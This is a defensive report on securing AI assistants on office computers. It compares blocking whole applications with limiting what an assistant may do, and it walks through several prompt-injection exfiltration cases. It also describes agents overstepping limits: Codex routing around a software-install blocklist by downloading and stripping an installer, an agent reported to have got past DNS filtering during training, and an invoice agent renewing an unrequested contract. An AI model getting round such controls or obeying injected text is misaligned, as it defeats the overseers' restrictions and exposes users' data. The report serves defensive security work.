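# Controlling AI assistants on computers: blocking applications versus restricting what they can do

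## How an AI assistant acts on a computer, and two ways to control it

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer requests and, in some cases, to act through tools. Some assistants only return text, while others read files, run commands, open web pages and send messages. The same product can do either, depending on its settings. Assistants that act, which much of the literature calls agents, now run on ordinary endpoints, meaning the computers and phones people work on. An organisation can control them by deciding which programs, browser extensions and AI websites its staff may use. It can also let an assistant run and limit what it may do to files, accounts and networks. The actions each approach can stop depend on how a typed request leads to a change on the computer.

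### From a request to an action

When an employee types "find the invoice and draft a reply", the model takes in that text and produces more text. The harness is the software around the model that offers it tools, carries out its calls to them and applies permissions. A tool is a function with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that searches a folder or sends an email. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The operating system runs beneath the harness and controls files and running programs.

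Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace the cycle for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, and for similar programs. Their example is a weather forecast that has to end up in a spreadsheet. For the invoice, the cycle runs roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles one long text for the model. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored memory, earlier conversation and the employee's request.
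2. The model returns a structured request, for instance a call to the file-search tool with "invoice" and a folder name as arguments.
3. The harness parses the request, checks it against whatever permission rules it has, and runs the tool if they allow it.
4. The tool asks the operating system for the files. The operating system checks whether the account behind the tool may read them, and returns either the contents or an error.
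5. The harness appends the result to the text and passes the whole back to the model, which returns another request, this time to create a draft in the employee's mail account.
6. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its limit on steps. The employee then sees an answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model's request to delete a folder is only text, and the folder is deleted only if the harness runs the call and the operating system accepts it. The harness may withhold the tool from the model, or it may pause for a person's approval before running the call.

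Where an organisation puts its rules affects whether they are enforced. An instruction such as "never send email without asking" belongs to the text of step 1. Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance steers the model's output without enforcing anything, and that later text can override it. A rule in step 3 or step 4 applies whatever the model has produced. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, bases its argument on this difference. It treats the model as untrusted and leaves the decision to a reference monitor, a part of the system that permits or rejects every action according to a policy. The policy should hold whether a bad request comes from an outsider's manipulation, an error or the model's own objectives.

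Step 3 is usually a weaker barrier than step 4. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to the user of an operating system, the tools to system calls, and the harness to the kernel, the protected core that controls access. But current harnesses are less well protected than a kernel. In all four OpenClaw-style assistants they examined, the code that enforces file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, which would be unacceptable in a kernel. They did not examine coding assistants, whose permissions they consider more tightly controlled.

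The draft in step 5 takes another route, through a connector, because the mailbox is on someone else's server. A connector is a link that lets the assistant read from or act in another service, and that service checks the credential the employee has granted. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and a Linux Foundation body now governs. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) outlines how it works. The assistant opens a session with an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data. The server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and an input format, and carries out the assistant's calls to them. It can also supply read-only data and ready-made prompts. Acharya and Gupta cite a survey of some 177,000 tools in public repositories, which found that the share able to change something,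 rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. These figures count the tools available and don't measure how often each is used.

### Whose files and credentials

In step 4 the operating system checks an account, which is normally the employee's own. BeyondTrust's *Using Endpoint Privilege Management with local AI agents*, documentation from a vendor of access-control software, states that by default a local agent runs as the signed-in user, with that user's permissions and credentials, and has no separate identity in the operating system. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* similarly states that Claude Code can help with anything the user can do from the command line.

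This arrangement is much older than AI assistants. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls access that a program uses without selecting it "ambient authority". When a Unix program opens a file, it presents no credential for that file, and the call succeeds if the account is allowed to open it. A text editor therefore also has all of the employee's access, but it opens the file the employee picks, while the assistant opens whichever file the model's output names.

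Taking away administrator rights protects the operating system from changes, but an assistant with ordinary user rights can generally still reach invoices, mail and saved keys. BeyondTrust concedes that its software cannot distinguish an agent working within standard-user rights from the user's normal behaviour. macOS can set narrower limits by denying a single application access to a folder that the user can open, and a sandbox can confine the assistant's processes to an environment with its own limits on files and network access.

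Some people run the model on their own hardware so that prompts stay off a supplier's servers. This moves only step 2 onto the laptop. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* sorts tools by where their code runs. The company's web search runs on its own infrastructure, while its command-line and text-editing tools run in the customer's application. Where a tool runs doesn't depend on where the model runs. A hosted model can trigger a command on the laptop, and by the same logic a model on the laptop can trigger a connector that sends a file to another country. Any isolation has to come from limits on the harness and the processes it starts.

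### Prompt injection

The invoice came from outside the organisation, and in step 5 its contents became part of the text that the model works from. Suppose the PDF contains a line in white letters with a command to forward last year's invoices to an unfamiliar address. If the model's next output is a request to forward them, that line is a prompt injection, which is text in a file, page or message that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction.

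*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the weakness to models receiving trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream, with no dependable separation between them. Databases once had a comparable flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command, and programmers dealt with it by sending commands and data separately. The nearest equivalents for a model are markers around the untrusted text and filters that look for instructions inside it, but persistent attackers have got past both. The paper conjectures that they will always get past defences that rely on the model. The evidence so far supports this, but nobody has proved it. An assistant also can't ignore every instruction it meets while working, because tool descriptions and add-ons legitimately tell it how to proceed.

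One of the eleven attacks the paper analyses involved Claude Code. A malicious prompt in a code file could lead the assistant to read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to `ping`, a command for testing network connections. `ping` looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker. The harness required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but it let `ping` run without it. In another case, text in a document or web page planted instructions in the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. Both cases show that these attacks were possible, but not how often they happen.

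### The confused deputy

The `ping` command ran under the user's account, with the user's own access. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority ends up using it on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

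Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write any output file to the system directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and more would be added. His colleagues added a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart.

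An assistant with a poisoned invoice is in a similar position, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, draws the same parallel for agents in general. The attacker supplies only text, and the assistant acts on it with the employee's authority. The assistant's position is in some ways worse than the compiler's. Tymshare's programmers could have examined every place where the compiler wrote a file, but an assistant's next call depends on text that nobody has seen before. Each added connector also brings another authority into the same session.

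Hardy preferred a different fix, which he called the capability solution. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Each capability both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so a user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In this strict sense, a capability is a kind of token. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it names. In operating-system designs from the 1960s onwards, the token also listed the operations it allowed, such as reading or writing.

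In product settings, "capability" has the far looser meaning of a feature or a permission. Operating systems have also used the word loosely. Miller and colleagues discuss the "POSIX capabilities" of Unix-like systems, a fixed set of flags, one of which gives the power to change the owner of any file on the machine. A switch marked "email access" is closer to such a flag than to Hardy's token, because it turns on a category of action for a whole installation, and the model's request carries no proof of a right to a particular mailbox or message. Most product switches are capabilities only in this loose sense, and for AI assistants the word ordinarily means something the assistant is able and allowed to do.

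While such a switch is on, the employee's request and the attacker's text use the same permission, so Hardy's problem remains. Strict capabilities would not fully remove it either. Miller and colleagues note that a program must also keep each authority tied to the purpose it was granted for, and a model that reads everything as one stream is poorly suited to that.

### Blocking the program or limiting the action

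Application-based control allows or blocks a whole program, browser extension, website or AI service. For example, a rule might block every program from publisher X on company laptops. BeyondTrust says its software can recognise programs by publisher, version, location on the disk or hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents). The rule takes effect before step 1, so an assistant that matches it never searches for an invoice, but other assistants are unaffected.

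Capability-based control allows or denies particular actions on particular resources, whichever assistant attempts them. An example of such a rule is "An AI assistant may read the Invoices folder and create email drafts; it may not read other folders, run commands or send email." The harness, the operating system and the mail service enforce the rule together. Under this rule, the white text in the PDF could not get last year's invoices sent, but it could still spoil the draft, and the employee would have to notice.

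The two kinds of control overlap more than their definitions suggest. The macOS privacy controls that BeyondTrust describes are set separately for each application, so an administrator who wants to keep every assistant out of the Documents folder must first know which programs are assistants. An installation's configuration consists of its capabilities, their scopes and the approval rules in force. Two copies of the same product can have very different configurations.

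The standard rule for how much a configuration should allow is what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. They also recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, an approach now called default deny. Users soon complain when an administrator forgets to permit something they need, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed in normal use.

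For the invoice, least privilege means letting the assistant read one folder and write one draft. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this principle is harder to apply to assistants than to phone apps, because an app does a fixed job and its developer can declare the permissions at installation, while an assistant receives a new job with each request. An employee may want a reply drafted in the morning and three folders reorganised in the afternoon, and permissions that cover both tasks are broader than either one needs. Reliably deriving the right permissions from each request is still an open research problem, so for now an administrator who sets permissions in advance for a team or a role has to accept that they will be somewhat broader than necessary.

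## Listing what an assistant can do and which combinations are dangerous

An administrator who wants to narrow an assistant's permissions must first know what they are, and they can vary within a single product. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes three agents that one installation can run: a personal agent with full access and no sandbox, a family agent that can only read the files in its workspace, and a public agent that can send messages but has no access to files or the command line. According to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, code that Amazon's workplace assistant writes in the web chat runs in an isolated environment with no internet access, while code it writes in the desktop version runs on the employee's own machine and can change files there. The inventory therefore needs an entry for each installation, and for each agent if an installation runs several.

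### What to record

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends recording the owner and business purpose of every agent, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. For an assistant on an endpoint, what it can reach and do can be divided into nine items.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Files it can read | The folders, and whose account opens them |
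| Files it can change | Creating, editing, moving and deleting, each separately |
| Commands | Whether it can run any, which ones, and whether a sandbox confines them |
| Screen and browser | Screenshots, control of mouse and keyboard, and whether the browser is logged in to the employee's accounts |
| Connectors and MCP servers | Every action each one offers, and the credential behind it |
| Memory | What carries over from one conversation to the next |
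| Outbound routes | Every way text can leave, including web requests, searches and messages |
| Unattended operation | Schedules and triggers, and the account they run under |
| Approval rules | Which actions wait for a person and which run at once |

The settings screen shows most of what an assistant can do, but not all. On Amazon Quick's desktop version, for example, the sandbox can always use the system's temporary directories, whichever folders the employee has selected. Those directories often hold copies of opened attachments.

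Listing a connector only by the name of its service is too coarse. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service carry different risks, although one connector may offer all four. An administrator should therefore list each action and its intended effect.

Tools described as "read-only" also need checking. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a blog post from a security vendor, explains that a search tool sends its query to whoever runs the search service. If the model puts a customer's name or a password into the query, the operator can find it in the server logs, even if the search returns nothing useful. A read-only email connector may still download attachments, and any malware inside them, to the laptop.

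Memory and scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because they outlast the conversation that created them. Amazon Quick's desktop version keeps facts from past conversations and details extracted from connected services, and AWS counts both as content that can influence later actions. In OpenClaw, the model can create a scheduled job that keeps running after the chat ends. The account a scheduled job uses also matters. Amazon Quick uses an employee's credentials when that employee asks it to do something, but its automated workflows use a service-level credential and can access whatever that credential permits, regardless of who created the workflow.

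The approval rules determine how far an error or an attack can get before anyone else can intervene. OpenAI calls the worst result an agent can produce before that point its "maximum completed effect". Including a line on this in each entry makes installations easier to compare. Approval at the last step doesn't cover every earlier step. If an assistant may read customer records freely but needs permission to send a message, it has already read the records by the time the request appears, and it may have another way to pass them on.

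### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The items in an inventory can each look harmless and still be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that jointly allow an attacker to steal data:

- the assistant has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

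The untrusted content carries the prompt injection, the private data is what the attacker wants to steal, and the outbound route sends it to the attacker. Removing any one of these three conditions stops this kind of theft, even if the model fully obeys the injected instruction. This is why Willison prefers avoiding the combination to buying a filter that claims to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in security.

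He names 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts by June 2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and several versions of ChatGPT. The list does not measure how often criminals succeed. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound route. But a vendor can do this only within its own product, and when a customer links tools from several suppliers, only the customer can see the whole combination.

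PromptArmor gives a hypothetical example with two connectors. One lets an assistant read internal articles in Confluence, a company knowledge base, and the other lets it read and answer customer tickets in Zendesk, a support system. An administrator who reviewed them separately might reasonably approve both, because Confluence alone gives the assistant private data but no way to send it out, while Zendesk alone gives it text from strangers and a way to reply but no internal articles. With both switched on, a customer can file a ticket with a hidden instruction, and the assistant may look up a confidential article and post it as the reply.

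Zendesk may not be harmless alone either. If the connector can open every customer's tickets, one customer could use a ticket to extract another's details. An email connector meets all three conditions by itself, because the mailbox holds contracts and invoices, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can forward what it finds. Willison describes the same problem with a connector for GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. That connector could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

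Many assistants also meet some of the conditions before anyone adds a connector. PromptArmor notes that built-in web browsing exposes an assistant to untrusted pages and gives it a way to send data out, since each page request can carry data to the server that receives it. Adding one source of private data to such an assistant meets the remaining condition.

AWS and PromptArmor disagree about whether to trust files that employees upload. AWS places them inside the organisation's "trust boundary", the set of sources the organisation considers safe, while PromptArmor says trust depends on where the file came from. For an invoice PromptArmor is surely right, because an employee can upload a supplier's PDF in good faith without noticing the white text hidden in it.

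Two agents can also have a dangerous combination of capabilities between them. On OpenClaw, messaging between agents is on by default, and an agent outside the sandbox can read the conversations of one inside it. An administrator who gives private files to one agent and web access to another gains little protection if the two can exchange messages, so the inventory should treat such agents as one.

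### One assistant in four configurations

In this invented example, an accounts department has the same assistant, running the same model, on four laptops, but has configured it differently on each.

- Configuration A is chat only. The assistant has no tools or memory, and its chat window neither loads images from the web nor shows clickable links.
- Configuration B is the same, but the assistant can also read one folder, called Invoices.
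- Configuration C adds web browsing to B, in a browser that is not logged in to any account.
- Configuration D gives the assistant the whole disk, a shell (a command line through which it can run programs) and the employee's email, with no approvals.

| | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound route | Files reachable | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only what the employee pastes | Only what the employee pastes | No | None | The employee acts on a false answer |
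| B | Yes | Yes, in suppliers' invoices | No | The Invoices folder, read only | The employee pays a fraudster whose bank details came from a poisoned invoice |
| C | Yes | Yes, in invoices and web pages | Yes, in web requests | The Invoices folder, read only | An attacker receives the contents of the folder |
| D | Yes | Yes, in files, web pages and email | Yes, by email or command | Every file that the employee's account can open | An attacker steals files, mail and saved keys, deletes files, and writes to colleagues in the employee's name |

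The model runs on its supplier's servers in all four cases, so the supplier receives whatever the assistant reads. The table covers only routes by which an outsider could obtain the data, because the supplier's access is a matter for the contract with the supplier.

The assistant can reach the same files in B and C, so an inventory that covered only files would record the two as identical. But a hidden line in one invoice might tell the assistant to open a web address with the names and amounts from the other invoices added to the end. To the harness this looks like an ordinary page visit, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log.

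PromptArmor has demonstrated a similar attack on Google's coding program Antigravity. Willison reports that a web page with instructions in one-pixel type led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out by visiting a malicious site. Those instructions came from a web page rather than a file, but either would work in configuration C.

D exposes far more files than C and allows kinds of damage that C doesn't. The shell can delete or overwrite anything the employee can, and if a folder synchronises with a shared drive, the deletion may spread to colleagues. Email lets the attacker write to people who trust the sender. Both C and D meet all three conditions of the trifecta, so an administrator deciding which to deal with first needs the last two columns of the table.

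### Damage that needs no outbound route

Suppose the administrator takes configuration B and, instead of browsing, lets the assistant delete files in the Invoices folder to clear out duplicates. The trifecta is still incomplete because there is no outbound route. Yet an attacker could hide an instruction in one invoice to delete all the others. Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection can do "even nastier" things.

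Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and widens the third condition. It distinguishes three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

(Meta's letters are unrelated to the configurations above.) "Changing state" means altering something such as a file, a record or a setting. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within one session, meaning one run of the model that starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three should not work without at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

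This leaves several options for configuration C. The assistant could browse without access to the invoices, read invoices but browse only to addresses supplied by a trusted source, or have a person approve each request. Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session, for example by browsing first and then losing its connection before it opens internal data. But the web pages it has read remain in its context, so after the switch it must have no way to send or change anything. Saved memory can also bring untrusted content from an earlier session into a new one.

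Willison at first welcomed the rule, then added a correction to his post. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but he objects that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. Meta's own example is an agent in a test environment, where an injected instruction would achieve nothing important. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a "sensitive system", and much of it disappears if an administrator applies that term to any company folder whose loss would hurt.

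AWS reduces the test to two conditions: the assistant can read content from outside the trust boundary, and it can take a consequential action. Access to private data is not a condition, so the test flags the deletion case whatever the files contain. It also flags many other assistants. AWS lists web searches as possible actions, because they send text outside, and lists search results as untrusted sources. An assistant that only searches the web could therefore meet both conditions. AWS lets the customer decide which actions are consequential and describes narrowing either condition as a way to reduce exposure, whereas Meta sets a limit that an agent either stays within or exceeds.

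Applied to configurations B and C and to some invented variants of B, the three tests come out as follows.

| Configuration | Trifecta complete? | Rule of Two requires supervision? | Both AWS conditions met? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | No | No | No | A misleading answer |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft of the invoices |
| B, with deletion allowed | No | Yes | Yes | An injected line deletes the invoices |
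| The same, in a folder of suppliers' public brochures | No | No | Yes | An injected line deletes the brochures |
| The same, in a confidential folder with only staff-written files | No | No | No | The assistant deletes the wrong files by mistake |

The last row involves no attacker. Meta states that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, or against less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The other two tests have the same gap because they also cover only ways an outsider could steer the assistant.

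OpenAI describes a mistake of this sort in which an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. Counting conditions would not have predicted this mistake, and the usual safeguard against it is least privilege.

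An administrator can apply the tests in order. Any entry that completes the trifecta should come first, because stolen data can't be recalled. Entries that combine untrusted content with the power to delete, overwrite, pay or publish should come next, whether or not the data is private. For every other entry, the administrator should check whether the assistant needs the access at all.

### Products that classify by capability

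Some vendors now sort their own products in a similar way. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, describes three profiles that OpenClaw offers during setup on Windows:

| Profile | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Seeing the screen and device information, without running commands |
| Standard | Also running commands, editing files, and converting speech to text and back |
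| Full access | Also the camera, location and browser control |

The user can then switch individual capabilities on or off, and can set each one to "always allowed" or "Ask every time". Two computers that both show "Full access" may therefore have different permissions, so the inventory should record these settings along with the profile.

The profile names are only a rough guide to risk. An assistant with the Read-only profile can see whatever is on the screen, which may include private data, such as an open mailbox, and untrusted content, such as a web page that an attacker wrote. It may also be able to send data out, depending on what the user has connected, such as the messaging services that OpenClaw supports. The largest increase in risk is probably from Read-only to Standard. Camera access is intrusive, but an assistant that can run commands can usually also read and delete files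 and open network connections, unless a sandbox prevents it.

According to OpenClaw's *Windows* documentation, a command runs on the PC only if the PC offers it, someone has approved it and the policy of the gateway, OpenClaw's central program, permits it. Taking photographs and recording the screen need explicit permission in that policy. If the PC later offers more commands, someone must approve them, but those already approved can continue to run.

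OpenAI attaches warnings to individual capabilities. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, the company's coding assistant. In Codex, the label applies to network access rather than the whole assistant, and the settings screen explains what changes when a developer turns that access on. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* says the label marks risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. The company also excludes labelled features from its standard representations and warranties, which an organisation's lawyers may want to know before anyone enables one.

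The label stays the same whatever else is switched on. Network access for Codex has the label whether the folder contains a practice exercise or the company's production keys, although there is little to steal in the first case. A feature without the label may still be unsafe for some organisations, because OpenAI removes the label when it judges that safeguards have improved enough for general use, and an organisation with more to lose may judge differently.

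OpenAI's advice on connected apps in Lockdown Mode comes closer to judging risk by combination. Lockdown Mode is a stricter ChatGPT setting that limits or disables features that reach the web or other services. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI rates reading from trusted apps as medium risk and treats writing as inherently riskier because someone may observe its effect. It rates any use of an untrusted app as high risk, along with writing in a trusted app if people outside the trusted group might see the result. By that standard, the Zendesk reply in PromptArmor's example would be high risk even if Zendesk were a fully trusted app, because the customer who planted the instruction reads the reply.

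## Deciding which applications and domains to block

An inventory covers only the assistants the organisation knows about. Employees also install assistants themselves or open them in a browser, a practice known as shadow AI. For some assistants in the inventory, narrowing their permissions will not be worth the work. In both cases an administrator can block everyone from running or reaching the product.

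### How a block recognises a product

Endpoint rules can identify a program by its file, and network rules can identify a service by its name or address, but each method has its own weak points.

| The rule goes by | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Reads the digital signature on the program file | A program without a signature |
| File hash | Compares a fingerprint of the file's contents with a list | Any update, because a changed file has a new hash |
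| Path | Looks at where the file is on the disk | A different installer, or a copy in another folder |
| Browser extension | Compares the extension's identifier with a list in the browser's settings | A browser that those settings don't cover |
| DNS name | Refuses to look up the service's numeric address | A VPN, or a different DNS server |
| URL category | Refuses every site that a filtering company has classed as AI | A site that is new or wrongly classed |
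| Cloud-app catalogue | Matches traffic to a list of known services, each marked as approved or not | A service missing from the list |

The support manual from Heimdal, a security vendor, explains how to block more than a dozen AI products using several of these methods. A publisher rule on "Anthropic, PBC" blocks Claude wherever the employee has installed it. For Microsoft's Copilot app, a rule on "Microsoft Corporation" would also block vital parts of Windows, so Heimdal tells customers to block Copilot's two program files by path. Path rules need more upkeep because file locations vary. Claude's location depends on which installer the employee used. The ChatGPT desktop app's folder name contains a version number, so a rule with the exact path stops working at the next update.

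Assistants built into another program are harder to block without affecting that program. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs inside the code editor VS Code and has no program file of its own to block. Blocking the addresses it contacts breaks other functions of the editor and may not stop the assistant. Heimdal's application control could cut off the editor's whole network connection, but the company concedes that this is generally unacceptable to developers. Heimdal instead advises administrators to forbid the plug-in through the editor's own settings or Windows group policy. For Opera, a browser with a built-in assistant, Heimdal can only block or restrict the whole browser.

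Meta AI and Grok run in the browser, with no other program on the laptop, so Heimdal blocks them by DNS name. DNS translates a name such as grok.com into a numeric address, and the filter withholds that address. Software, like people, can look for ways around such a filter. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an agent had got past DNS filtering during a training run, though not on an office computer. Rules on numeric addresses are even weaker for AI services. Heimdal notes that the assistant Manus keeps adding new addresses, and Heimdal's lists for ChatGPT and Codex share two addresses, so a rule on those would affect both products.

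URL categories save work because one rule covers hundreds of sites, but unlike a cloud-app catalogue, they can't distinguish between products in the same category. Microsoft's *Block Access to Unsanctioned AI Apps with Defender for Cloud Apps* describes a catalogue that scores AI services on their data handling, compliance certificates and security. The administrator reviews the services that staff already use and marks each as sanctioned or unsanctioned, and can allow one coding assistant while blocking another.

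Many products need more than one rule. ChatGPT, for example, is both a desktop program and a website, so an employee can open the site if only the program is blocked. Rules on the office network also stop applying when an employee takes a laptop home, unless its traffic still passes through the company's filter.

### Blocklists and default deny

All these rules can be used in a blocklist, which stops whatever is listed and lets everything else run. Most can also be used in a default-deny allowlist, which lets only what is listed run. The choice matters when a rule fails. For example, if an update changes a program's hash, a blocklist lets the new version run, while an allowlist blocks it until someone approves it, even though staff may need it.

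Allowlists also have gaps. If a path rule allows everything in a folder that employees can write to, they can run any program they copy there. Allowing all software from a large publisher removes the need to approve each update, but it also allows any AI product the publisher releases later. Default deny is difficult to apply to websites in most offices because people often need new sites. An organisation may well use an allowlist for programs and a blocklist for AI sites instead.

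Airlock Digital's *Taking Control of Agentic AI Workers with a Prevention First Approach* uses Codex to show the difference between a blocklist and default deny. Airlock sells allowlisting software, and this is a single demonstration of its own product. Someone asked Codex to install Sumatra PDF, a document reader, on a Windows computer. A blocklist rule blocked `winget`, the Windows tool for installing software, and default deny blocked every unapproved program.

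Codex tried `winget`, then tried it again in a new command-line session, and the blocklist stopped both attempts. It then downloaded the installer from the product's website, which no rule prevented. It tried several times to start the installer, once after removing the mark that Windows puts on downloaded files, and default deny blocked every attempt. Finally, it downloaded a version that needs no installation and put it in the user's folder. Default deny blocked this version too when the user tried to open it.

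The blocklist blocked the one tool it named, but Codex bypassed it on the third attempt. Default deny worked because it didn't depend on predicting which route Codex would take. The downloads still succeeded, though, which Airlock admits is "not ideal". Controlling which programs may start doesn't limit what an approved program can do by itself, including sending data to a website. The demonstration also involved no attacker and no comparison with other products, so it doesn't show how often default deny would work.

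In a second demonstration, Airlock asked a restricted agent to log in to a remote server for which the user already had a key. The agent could not start the login program because nobody had explicitly allowed it, even though nobody had blocked it. After several attempts, the agent stopped trying and gave the user the commands to run manually. If the restriction applies only to programs that the agent starts, the user can still log in by pasting those commands into a terminal.

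### The case for blocking, and Gartner's advice

A block takes effect before the assistant's harness runs, so it doesn't depend on the product's own permission settings working as described. This matters most for tools that nobody has reviewed, which default deny stops even if the administrator has never heard of them. Default deny is also simple to audit, because an auditor can read the list of allowed programs and then try to start a program that isn't on it. Checking a capability policy means going through folders, connectors and approval rules for each installation.

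Blocking is also quick to put in place. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A company in that position may not have weeks to work out a safe configuration.

In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. These browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, include an assistant that can read pages and act on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases and the loss of company data to the AI service behind the browser.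 Gartner also foresaw employees telling the browser to complete their security training.

According to the report, an organisation could lift the block if it assessed the AI service behind a browser and found its protections good enough, although organisations with little tolerance for risk might need the block for longer. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security company, told TechNewsWorld that this assessment would be extremely hard in practice because suppliers do not let customers audit their models.

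Gartner's note of 25 May 2026, *Shadow AI Demands Stricter Endpoint Application Control*, covers more than browsers. Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control* says the note favours structured allowlisting and addresses three forms of shadow AI: productivity tools that employees adopt, extensions that developers install, and AI features that suppliers add to existing products. According to Pluto Security, the note combines stricter application control with tighter user privileges and dedicated software for controlling AI use. Pluto also quotes its concession that "Not all AI usage can be detected or controlled by the cybersecurity organization." Both companies sell security products for this purpose, and Gartner named Pluto as a sample supplier, so neither company's account of the note is disinterested.

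A companion note of 2 June proposed an alternative to a blanket ban. Staff would test agents and AI browsers in an isolated sandbox and move through four stages towards controlled use in normal work, each with its own limits on identities and data. By mid-2026, Gartner's position was therefore to block unknown programs by default and admit useful ones under supervision.

### Where blocking falls short

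A rule that allows or blocks a product treats every configuration of it the same way. In the accounts department described earlier, the chat-only configuration A would be allowed or blocked together with configuration D, which has access to the whole disk, a shell and email. Gartner (2026) similarly warned that governing all agents uniformly can make them fail, most often where an organisation doesn't distinguish an agent's ability to act from the scope of its access. It predicts that such failures will lead 40% of enterprises to demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, but no measurements support this forecast yet.

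There is a second gap when a supplier adds AI to a program that the organisation has already approved. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* says that blocking Comet or Atlas may be straightforward, but restricting Chrome, which now includes Google's Gemini assistant, is far harder because so many people depend on it. The company also found a flaw that let a browser extension hijack Gemini's side panel. Palo Alto sells a competing browser, but the difficulty is real and matches Heimdal's problem with Opera. Rowe, in *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*, summarises a warning from Zscaler, another security vendor, that AI features inside business software are often on by default and that older filters miss them. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece, calls a ban on AI browsers futile for this reason. That seems too strong, because a ban still removes browsers such as Comet,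 and the AI features inside approved software need separate settings with or without one.

Domain rules may not distinguish company accounts from personal ones. An employee may sign in to an approved chatbot with a personal account, which the company's contract and settings don't cover. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* cites a Gartner survey in which more than 57% of employees used personal AI accounts for work. To close this gap, a company needs a rule that allows only company accounts to sign in.

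The rules also cover only equipment that the organisation manages. An employee can photograph a document with a private phone, or send it to a home computer and paste it into a chatbot there. The chatbot can't reach the company's disk, which limits the damage, but the organisation has no record of what the employee shared. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that people who get used to AI browsers at home will bring the habit to work through personal devices and browser synchronisation.

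### How often people work around bans

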